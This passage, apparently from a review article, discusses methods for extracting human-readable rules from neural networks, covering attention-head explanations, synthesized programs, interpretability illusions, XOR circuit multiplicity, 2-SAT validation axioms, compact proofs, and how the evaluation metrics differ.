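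The check is easy to pass because it needs only one distractor among thousands of input features, and a value score as weak as −0.007 is enough. Friedman and colleagues don't report how many features would pass by chance, so these shares are better read as counts of possible absence rules.

Two further results suggest that some distractors do have an effect. Among ordinary texts containing a skip-gram pattern, the output feature was less active on average when the distractor was also present. For first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues took texts that activated the feature and added copies of the word that most strongly triggers the distractor to the beginning. The average activation fell further with each added copy. This intervention is stronger evidence than the comparison of ordinary texts, but any added word takes some attention and shifts the positions of the others, and the paper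 reports no control with neutral words.

The evidence for counting rules consists of a few examples. One feature in the first layer responds to repetitions of "games". In the four texts the paper shows, the word occurs four, three, two and two times, and the feature's highest activations are 0.79, 0.63, 0.58 and 0.51. The extraction method doesn't find such rules automatically, because it assumes that a query attends to one key at a time. It also assumes that the same features attract attention and determine the output. This can fail, for example, when a head attends to the previous position regardless of its content and then copies information about the meaning of the token there.

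### Programs that predict attention maps

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) describes attention heads with ordinary code instead of a fixed set of rule types. For each head, the researchers recorded attention maps on simple children's stories and gave a summary of them to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. The language model then wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a predicted attention map. The function can use language-processing tools, for instance to find a word's grammatical role. The language model revised the function once, after feedback on its best and worst predictions, and the researchers kept the better of the two versions.

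The task is sometimes easy. In one sample prompt, for a first-layer head in GPT-2 small, every listed token puts at least 96% of its attention on itself. A program that makes each token attend only to itself would describe that head almost perfectly on the prompt's sentence.

The researchers measured the overlap between the real map $A$ and the predicted map $\hat A$ as

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

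Suppose a token's real attention to three positions is 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and a program predicts 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The smaller values at each position add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The measure is stricter than it may appear, since the program scores 67% despite putting 80% of the attention in the right place.

The study covered all 1,664 heads in four models (144 each in BERT-base and GPT-2 small, 704 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 672 in Llama-3B), with one program per head. Claude and the other language model wrote fewer than 4,000 candidate programs, at a cost of about $150. When each head could use the best program written for any head in its model, the average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix gives averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference. BERT, whose heads can attend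 in both directions, did worse than the other three models.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that overlap rises with model size because heads in larger models are more specialized. Simpler explanations are possible. The two larger models had more than four times as many candidate programs as GPT-2. A narrow set of recurring programs also accounts for most of Llama-3B's heads, so many of those heads might follow the same simple pattern.

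### Programs written for other heads

The program written for a head was the best one for it in only about six of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704. The programs written for each head had an average overlap of 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama, well below the appendix averages for the best programs.

This doesn't invalidate the matches, because a program can accurately describe a head it wasn't written for. But the language model mostly failed to work out an individual head's behaviour from its examples. Instead, it produced a library of common attention patterns, and a search through that library found the matches. A much smaller library might work nearly as well.

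The same program can stand for many heads, although those heads may do different things. Two heads that attend to the previous token can copy different information from it because they have different value matrices. Hayes and colleagues' programs describe only where a head attends, while Friedman and colleagues' value scores also cover part of what the head does with the tokens it attends to.

This difference may explain why the two papers disagree about GPT-2's later layers, where skip-gram rules fit worse but Python programs fit better. Programs that attend mainly to the first token fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads. A head may attend to the first token most of the time and occasionally do something more complicated. The overlap measure averages over every token, so a simple program scores high on such a head. Friedman and colleagues test features on the texts that activate them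 most, which are more likely to include the complicated cases.

### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes and colleagues tested whether the programs preserve what a model can do by replacing heads' attention maps with the programs' predictions during a run, starting with the heads whose programs had the highest overlap. The heads kept their original value and output matrices.

In the most favourable case, replacing a quarter of a model's heads raised its perplexity by 16%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so a 16% increase is like going from 10 options to 11.6. Replacing 30% to 40% of the models' heads caused no significant drop in accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each score came from only 200 questions, so small drops would be hard to detect.

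These results need a comparison, because many heads in a language model have little effect on its output. If replacing a head with a program barely changes the model's output, either the program captured what the head was doing or the head was doing almost nothing. The second explanation is more likely when the best-matched heads are replaced first. Those heads tend to have simple attention patterns, and heads that do little often have a simple pattern called an attention sink, in which they attend mostly to the first token.

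The paper compares its programs with bad ones. Replacing only 5% of TinyLlama's heads with simple positional patterns raised its perplexity by more than 1,000%. With a quarter of its heads replaced by programs from the wrong category, Llama-3B scored 48% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense where guessing gives 50%. However, a bad program can do damage by making a head copy the wrong information. Beating a bad program shows that the right one avoids this damage, but deleting the head might avoid it equally well.

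Setting the same heads' outputs to zero would therefore be a more informative baseline. If the model works better with the programs than with zeros, the programs must preserve something useful. If it works equally well with both, a small rise in perplexity shows only that the model didn't need those heads. This is plausible because earlier pruning studies found that language models can do without many of their heads. Hayes and colleagues compare the slight improvements they saw on some benchmarks to the effect of pruning unnecessary heads.

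The overlap measure is still useful in practice, because pairs of heads and programs with higher overlap tended to have a smaller rise in perplexity. The absolute rank correlation was above 0.9 for every model. But a substantial fraction of heads had overlaps below 60%, which the researchers consider the main reason accuracy fell at high replacement levels.

### Tracing attention on a single prompt

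Skip-gram lists and Python programs are meant to apply to any text. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) instead explains why a head attends to a particular position in one prompt. It uses the same sum over pairs of features as Friedman and colleagues, but with the activations from that prompt, and ranks the pairs by the size of their contribution to the attention score. It also calculates how much each head contributes to a connection between two features, so researchers can see which heads to examine.

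Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" forward attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" made the model predict generic aunt names instead. This required changing between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention of the other heads was held fixed, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

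The method can also reveal rules that a researcher wouldn't have guessed. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another group does so if they don't. The model doesn't seem to recall the right colour and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads help check sums like 18 + 5 = 23 by matching a feature for numbers five apart with the 5 in the question.

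These experiments give better causal evidence about specific features than either of the other methods, but only for the prompts tested. The method also doesn't explain how attention scores compete, only the scores themselves. A distractor like `twitter` would appear as a high score at another position, and a researcher would have to look for it. Kamath and colleagues say they have no automatic way to find important inhibitory effects. Researchers have also recently looked for the directions that queries and keys share, for example in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* and in Franco and Crovella's *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025).

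Turning explanations of individual prompts into a general rule takes further experiments. Claude Haiku 3.5 splits a year like 1776 into the tokens `1` and `776`. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that attends from the second token to the first, and explanations of single examples suggest that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The head also links parts of long words and connects line breaks, so a rule based on years alone would cover only a fraction of its behaviour.

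Another head seems to follow the rule of attending to things that don't belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences stating that five cities are all in one country, when one of them isn't. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The weights help explain this, because they give the country's query and its own cities' keys opposing directions. But many of the ordinary texts in which the head is active don't clearly fit the rule, and some have nothing to do with places. A program written from the 185 sentences would predict the head's attention well on similar sentences but could be wrong about much of what the head does elsewhere. Hayes and colleagues' programs could be wrong in the same way, because the language model that wrote them had seen the heads' attention only on children's stories.

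## Whether an extracted rule is the one the model uses

Suppose a model reads strings in which `a` opens a bracket and `b` closes one, and outputs yes or no. Two possible rules for the model are "the brackets are balanced" and "there are as many `a`s as `b`s". Both rules accept `ab` and `aabb`. Only the second accepts `abba`, which has two of each letter but whose second `b` has no bracket to close.

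If the model really checks for balance, the fidelity of the counting rule depends entirely on the test strings. For strings of 20 symbols, it would be:

| Test strings | Counting rule agrees with the model |
|---|---|
| Balanced strings only | 100% |
| All strings, equally likely | 84% |
| Strings with ten `a`s and ten `b`s | 9% |

Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 letters drawn from a two-letter alphabet, 184,756 have ten of each letter, and only 16,796 of those are balanced. The bracket program decompiled from a model's weights has the same weakness, since it ignores order and its 99% match was measured on valid strings.

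These two rules compute different functions, so better test strings can tell them apart. When two procedures always give the same answer, as keeping a count of open brackets and repeatedly deleting matched pairs do, telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network. That evidence can also fit more than one account.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before they try to read a rule from them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified network still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The models had to choose the closing bracket that matched an opening bracket at least 10 positions back. They were nearly perfect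 on bracket arrangements absent from training, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

The head in the second layer finds the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The researchers simplified its queries and keys, either by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most or by replacing each vector with the nearest cluster centre. With only four directions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar ones, its predictions often differed, although the original was still nearly always right. A rule based on those four directions would therefore look accurate in ordinary tests but wrongly predict that the model fails on new arrangements.

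The simplified vectors seem to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how this can happen in a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The two directions with the most variation were enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the simplified network kept at least four directions.

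Another simplification had the opposite effect. When the researchers made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring position, the simplified model behaved like the original in every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Any description of a head as an exact lookup makes the same simplification, so it could overestimate how well the original model generalises.

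The researchers found similar gaps in models trained on Java code, which they simplified one head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gap came from a head that appears to be an induction head. When the next character belonged to a name used earlier, simplifying this head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting.

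Testing on a wider range of inputs can reveal a mismatch, but only if someone thinks to include the right kind of input. The exact-lookup version passed the test on new arrangements, and only the test on deeper nesting showed the difference.

### What attention maps leave open

A head that attends to the last unmatched bracket is easy to interpret, but training doesn't always produce one. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer models on strings with two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All the models were at least 97% accurate, but most of their attention maps did not show this pattern. The researchers compared maps from 40 random initialisations on the same string by summing the squared differences between entries. The average difference was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for random maps.

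Their theory explains why so many patterns work. It considers a network whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth. Suppose someone inserts $\beta$ copies of a matched pair of brackets into a string. If each pair adds a vector $u$ to the second layer's attention output and everything else adds $v$, layer normalisation passes on roughly

$$\frac{v+\beta u}{\lVert v+\beta u\rVert}.$$

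As $\beta$ grows, this approaches $u/\lVert u\rVert$, and the information in $v$ about which bracket is still open disappears. A model that is right at every length therefore needs $u=0$, so that the two brackets in a matched pair cancel out. Wen and colleagues prove that this balance condition is necessary under mild assumptions, and sufficient with suitable first-layer outputs and a large enough MLP.

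The condition barely constrains where the head attends. Even a head that attends equally to every position can satisfy it, and the MLP can then compute which bracket is still open. Trained models with attention fixed to be uniform were more than 99% accurate. So the whole network can handle the bracket structure correctly even when an attention map contains no trace of it.

Wen and colleagues also prove that two transformers that behave differently can have the same weight matrix at any chosen place in the network, so one matrix alone isn't enough to identify what a whole network computes. They construct such pairs by deleting weights from a large random network, so the proof doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks.

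The balance condition is a useful rule, though it describes the whole network. The researchers penalized models during training for changing their predictions when a balanced string was added at the front. This improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Examining the whole network doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP small enough for them to enumerate possible explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

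They found 85 circuits that gave every correct answer with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, by dividing its activations into "on" and "off" in a way that fitted the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

One set of activations can support two interpretations. Suppose, for example, that one neuron outputs the sum of the inputs, another outputs 2 minus the sum, and later layers compute XOR from these values.

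| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | On if above 0.5 | On if above 1.5 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | only neuron 2 | only neuron 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | both | neither | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | both | neither | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | only neuron 1 | only neuron 1 | 0 |

Two thresholds for counting a neuron as on give different rules, and both rules fit all four inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, neuron 1 computes "at least one input is 1", neuron 2 computes "at least one input is 0", and the answer is 1 if both are on. With a threshold of 1.5, they compute "both inputs are 1" and "both inputs are 0", and the answer is 1 if neither is on.

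An intervention could distinguish between the two readings. Suppose a researcher takes neuron 1's value of 2 from the run on 1, 1 and inserts it into the run on 0, 1. Under the first reading, both neurons are still on and the output should be 1. Under the second, neuron 1 is now on and the output should be 0.

Stronger interventions of this kind, a common reply to the problem, did not establish which algorithm the real network used. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could carry out their steps. They scored each match by interchange accuracy, which is how often swapping activations between runs has the effect the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms had matches with perfect scores, 159 in total.

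As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four had no clear further effect.

These counts overstate the problem for someone who only wants to know the rule, because the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a different explanation. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, so there are few chances to rule out an explanation. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, but those layers were also tiny. Nobody has done a comparable count for a language model. Still, two different algorithms passed the same causal test perfectly, so passing it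 doesn't show that an algorithm is the only one that fits.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which one the model uses, since simplicity didn't single one out in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out as well as those it includes. They also consider the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that predicts what the model will do and how it will respond to changes. They note that classical mechanics has two formulations that use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. The pragmatic option is reasonable if the rival explanations agree on the inputs and changes that matter. If they don't, researchers can test the model where the explanations disagree.

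### When two interpretations are equivalent

Another reply is to treat some explanations as the same. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Their method, Congruity, estimates whether two models share an interpretation without finding out what it is:

1. Make a variant of each model by changing components that don't affect the behaviour under study.
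2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.
4. Repeat with new variants. If $p$ is the share of comparisons in which a model is closer to its own variant, the score is $1-|2p-1|$.

If the two models are interchangeable, $p$ should be about one half and the score about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, $p$ is 1 and the score is 0.

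Sun and Toneva tested this on their compiled list-checking models. Models built from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore reflected both small and large differences in procedure.

They also tested pretrained models on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also have similar designs and training, which could make their activations similar for other reasons. Comparing two models from the same family that solve the task differently would be a better test.

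A theorem relates the similarity of activations to the similarity of interpretations:

$$\varepsilon \ \ge\ \frac{d-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{L+1}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the distance between the two interpretations' sets of possible implementations, and $d$ is the distance between the models' activations. $\Delta$ limits how much the models' outputs differ, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ limit how far each model's activations are from a linear relation to its outputs. $L$ limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the activations. If the activations differ by more than the correction terms, the interpretations can't be very close.

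The reverse inference is weaker when an interpretation is vague. At the extreme, an interpretation with a single step, like the one-rule abstract state machine, makes any two models with the same outputs count as equivalent. Congruity also requires a separate circuit analysis to identify the components that matter.

### A satisfiability solver judged by axioms

A researcher judging a proposed program needs a standard for each of its steps as well as for its answers. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms for judging both and applies them to a transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT.

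A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses of the form "a or b", where a and b are variables that may be negated. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. For example, ($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$) is satisfiable, because setting $x_0$ to true and the other variables to false makes both clauses true. The model reads a formula with ten clauses and up to five variables and predicts whether it is satisfiable. It has two layers, with one attention head in the first and four in the second. The researchers generated two million random formulas, half of them satisfiable, and trained the model on 60% of them. It was 99.76% accurate on the rest.

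The first layer works as a parser. At the second variable of each clause, its head attends mainly to that variable and the one before it, so the position can store the whole clause. Palumbo and colleagues also calculated from the weights how far attention could depart from this pattern. In every clause except the first, most of the attention stays within the clause for any formula. In the first clause, any excess goes to an opening bracket, which carries no useful information. The second layer's heads mostly attend to the positions that store clauses.

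Attention maps didn't explain the second layer. Its attention always lowers the score for "satisfiable" by a similar amount, so the decision must come from the MLP. Only 34 of the MLP's 512 neurons matter, and all of them raise that score. Each responds to formulas that are satisfied by particular assignments. With five variables there are 32 possible assignments, and together the neurons check all of them.

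A neuron can check an assignment by looking for clauses that the assignment makes false. If the neuron has a positive bias and each such clause contributes a large negative amount, it stays on only when none of them is present. The real neurons are less tidy, since most respond to several assignments. The proposed program is:

```
clauses = parse(formula)
on[n]   = rule_n(assignments that satisfy clauses)
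answer  = satisfiable if any on[n], otherwise unsatisfiable
```

This is a brute-force search. Efficient algorithms for 2-SAT exist, but one isn't necessary for five variables. With thirty variables, there would be more than a billion assignments to check.

Palumbo and colleagues wrote two versions of the neuron rules. The simpler one lists assignments joined by OR, so the neuron is on if any of them satisfies the formula. The other is a decision tree with at most four outcomes, which can also represent assignments that make the neuron less active.

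### Four checks on each step

To compare the program with the network, the researchers need a function that translates activations into the program's values and another that translates them back. For the parser, for instance, the first function finds the clause whose typical activation vector is most similar to the recorded one. Four axioms then apply to each step:

- **Prefix equivalence:** after running from the start, the program has the same values as the translated activations.
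- **Component equivalence:** the same holds when the program runs only this step, starting from the model's own translated activations.
- **Prefix replaceability:** replacing all the model's steps so far with the program's leaves the final answer unchanged.
- **Component replaceability:** replacing only this step leaves the final answer unchanged.

The table gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for each check's failure rate. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the trees and the second is for the lists.

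| Check | Parser | Neurons, trees | Neurons, lists | Final OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 1.3%, 0.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3%, 0.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The parser never produced a wrong clause on the test set if "$x_0$ or $x_1$" counts as the same clause as "$x_1$ or $x_0$". If the order has to match, the failure rate is 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable because it makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second layer, but the result can depend heavily on which clauses count as equal.

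Different checks can favour different versions of the neuron rules. The trees predict the neurons' states better than the lists do, but the lists better preserve the model's answers. One likely reason is that the lists produce an almost perfect solver. If together they cover all 32 assignments, the program is always right and disagrees with the model only when the model is wrong. This would happen on about 0.24% of formulas, close to the 0.3% in the table. The program would then reproduce none of the model's errors, despite an overall fidelity of over 99%.

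The OR step also depends on inflating the activations. A neuron counts as on when its activation exceeds 0.5, but its activation is then set to 2 when the rule's output is converted back, which is enough to force the answer "satisfiable". In the real network, several moderately active neurons may have to add up to the same effect. Without the inflated value, the substitution changes 24.9% of answers with the trees and 13.5% with the lists. The network's last step is therefore closer to a weighted sum than to a true OR.

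Checking each step separately can miss errors that carry forward. Palumbo and colleagues showed this by making the parser in their program replace each clause with a random one 1% of the time. The results of the component checks on the later steps didn't change, but in the prefix checks the failure rate for the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

The axioms can also detect a difference that causal scrubbing misses. Suppose a network stores $1/x$, but the proposed explanation is that it stores $x$. Causal scrubbing swaps activations between inputs with the same $x$, which changes nothing, so the wrong explanation passes. The equivalence axioms can reject it if the translation has to be linear, because no linear function turns $1/x$ into $x$ across a range of values. If any translation is allowed, it can compute the reciprocal, and the wrong explanation passes the axioms too.

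The researchers also tested Nanda and others' well-known account of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. It passed almost perfectly when internal states with the same effect on later steps counted as equal. When the researchers instead rounded the values in the second step to one decimal place, the account failed its equivalence checks completely. It captures what later steps use, but not the exact values the network computes.

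### Proofs built from an interpretation

Tests on sampled inputs can miss rare failures. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used interpretations to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

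The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of it. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the interpretation to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For everything the interpretation doesn't explain, the proof assumes the worst-case values. If the model still gives the right answer, it must also do so on the real inputs these cases cover.

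| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the interpretation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is shorter still, but it can't rule out failures on nearly 30% of inputs. The model fails less often than that, and the difference comes from small irregularities in the weights that the interpretation treats as noise.

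Gross and colleagues consider this kind of noise the main obstacle to larger proofs. Suppose ten components can each shift a score by 1 in either direction. If the shifts are independent, they typically add up to about 3, but a proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to allow for 10. Adding more components or layers widens the gap.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score an explanation on accuracy and simplicity together, and cites follow-up work by Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025). The proof is valid even if the interpretation is wrong, because a bad interpretation only weakens the guarantee. For the same reason, a good guarantee doesn't show that the interpretation is unique. The guarantee also concerns how often the model is right, not whether a rule reproduces the model's mistakes.

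### Comparing the measures

Research on rule extraction uses several similar-looking scores that measure different things. The last column gives the score of a rule that explains little or nothing.

| Measure | Used for | What it counts | Uninformative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match accuracy | Programs decompiled from weights | Inputs on which program and model make the same predictions at every scored position | Low for long outputs, higher for one-token answers |
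| F1 | Skip-gram lists for attention features | Correct predictions that a feature is active, penalised for misses and false alarms | 0.67 when half the texts are positive |
| Overlap | Python programs for attention maps | Attention that the real and predicted maps share, divided by the attention in either | High for heads that nearly always attend to the same place |
| $R^2$ | Decision trees for OthelloGPT's neurons | Share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree predicts | 0 |
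| Classifier fidelity | J-Miner's rules | Inputs on which rule and model choose the same label | 50% to 57% |
| Interchange accuracy | Algorithms for XOR networks | Swapped activations that have the predicted effect | Depends on how often a swap changes the answer |
| Failure rate | The 2-SAT program | Formulas on which a step's values or the final answer differ | Depends on the check |
| Proven accuracy | Finding the largest of four numbers | Smallest share of inputs the model can be getting right | 0% |

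The same rule can get very different scores depending on the metric and the test inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on 10 of 100 inputs and 0 on the rest, and a rule predicts 3 on five of those ten inputs and 0 everywhere else. The rule agrees with the neuron on 95% of inputs, but its F1 is 0.67, its $R^2$ is 0.44, and its score under the overlap formula is 50%. Testing it on the ten active inputs and only ten inactive ones lowers agreement to 75% and leaves F1 unchanged.

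The scores also measure different things. An $R^2$ of 0.7 for a neuron, an overlap of 70% for an attention map and a fidelity of 70% for a classifier can't be ranked, because a neuron's activation, a head's attention and a model's final choice are not equally hard to predict. A fair comparison needs the same target, the same inputs and the same measure. The choice of measure can still determine which method scores better, as it did between the trees and the lists for the 2-SAT model.
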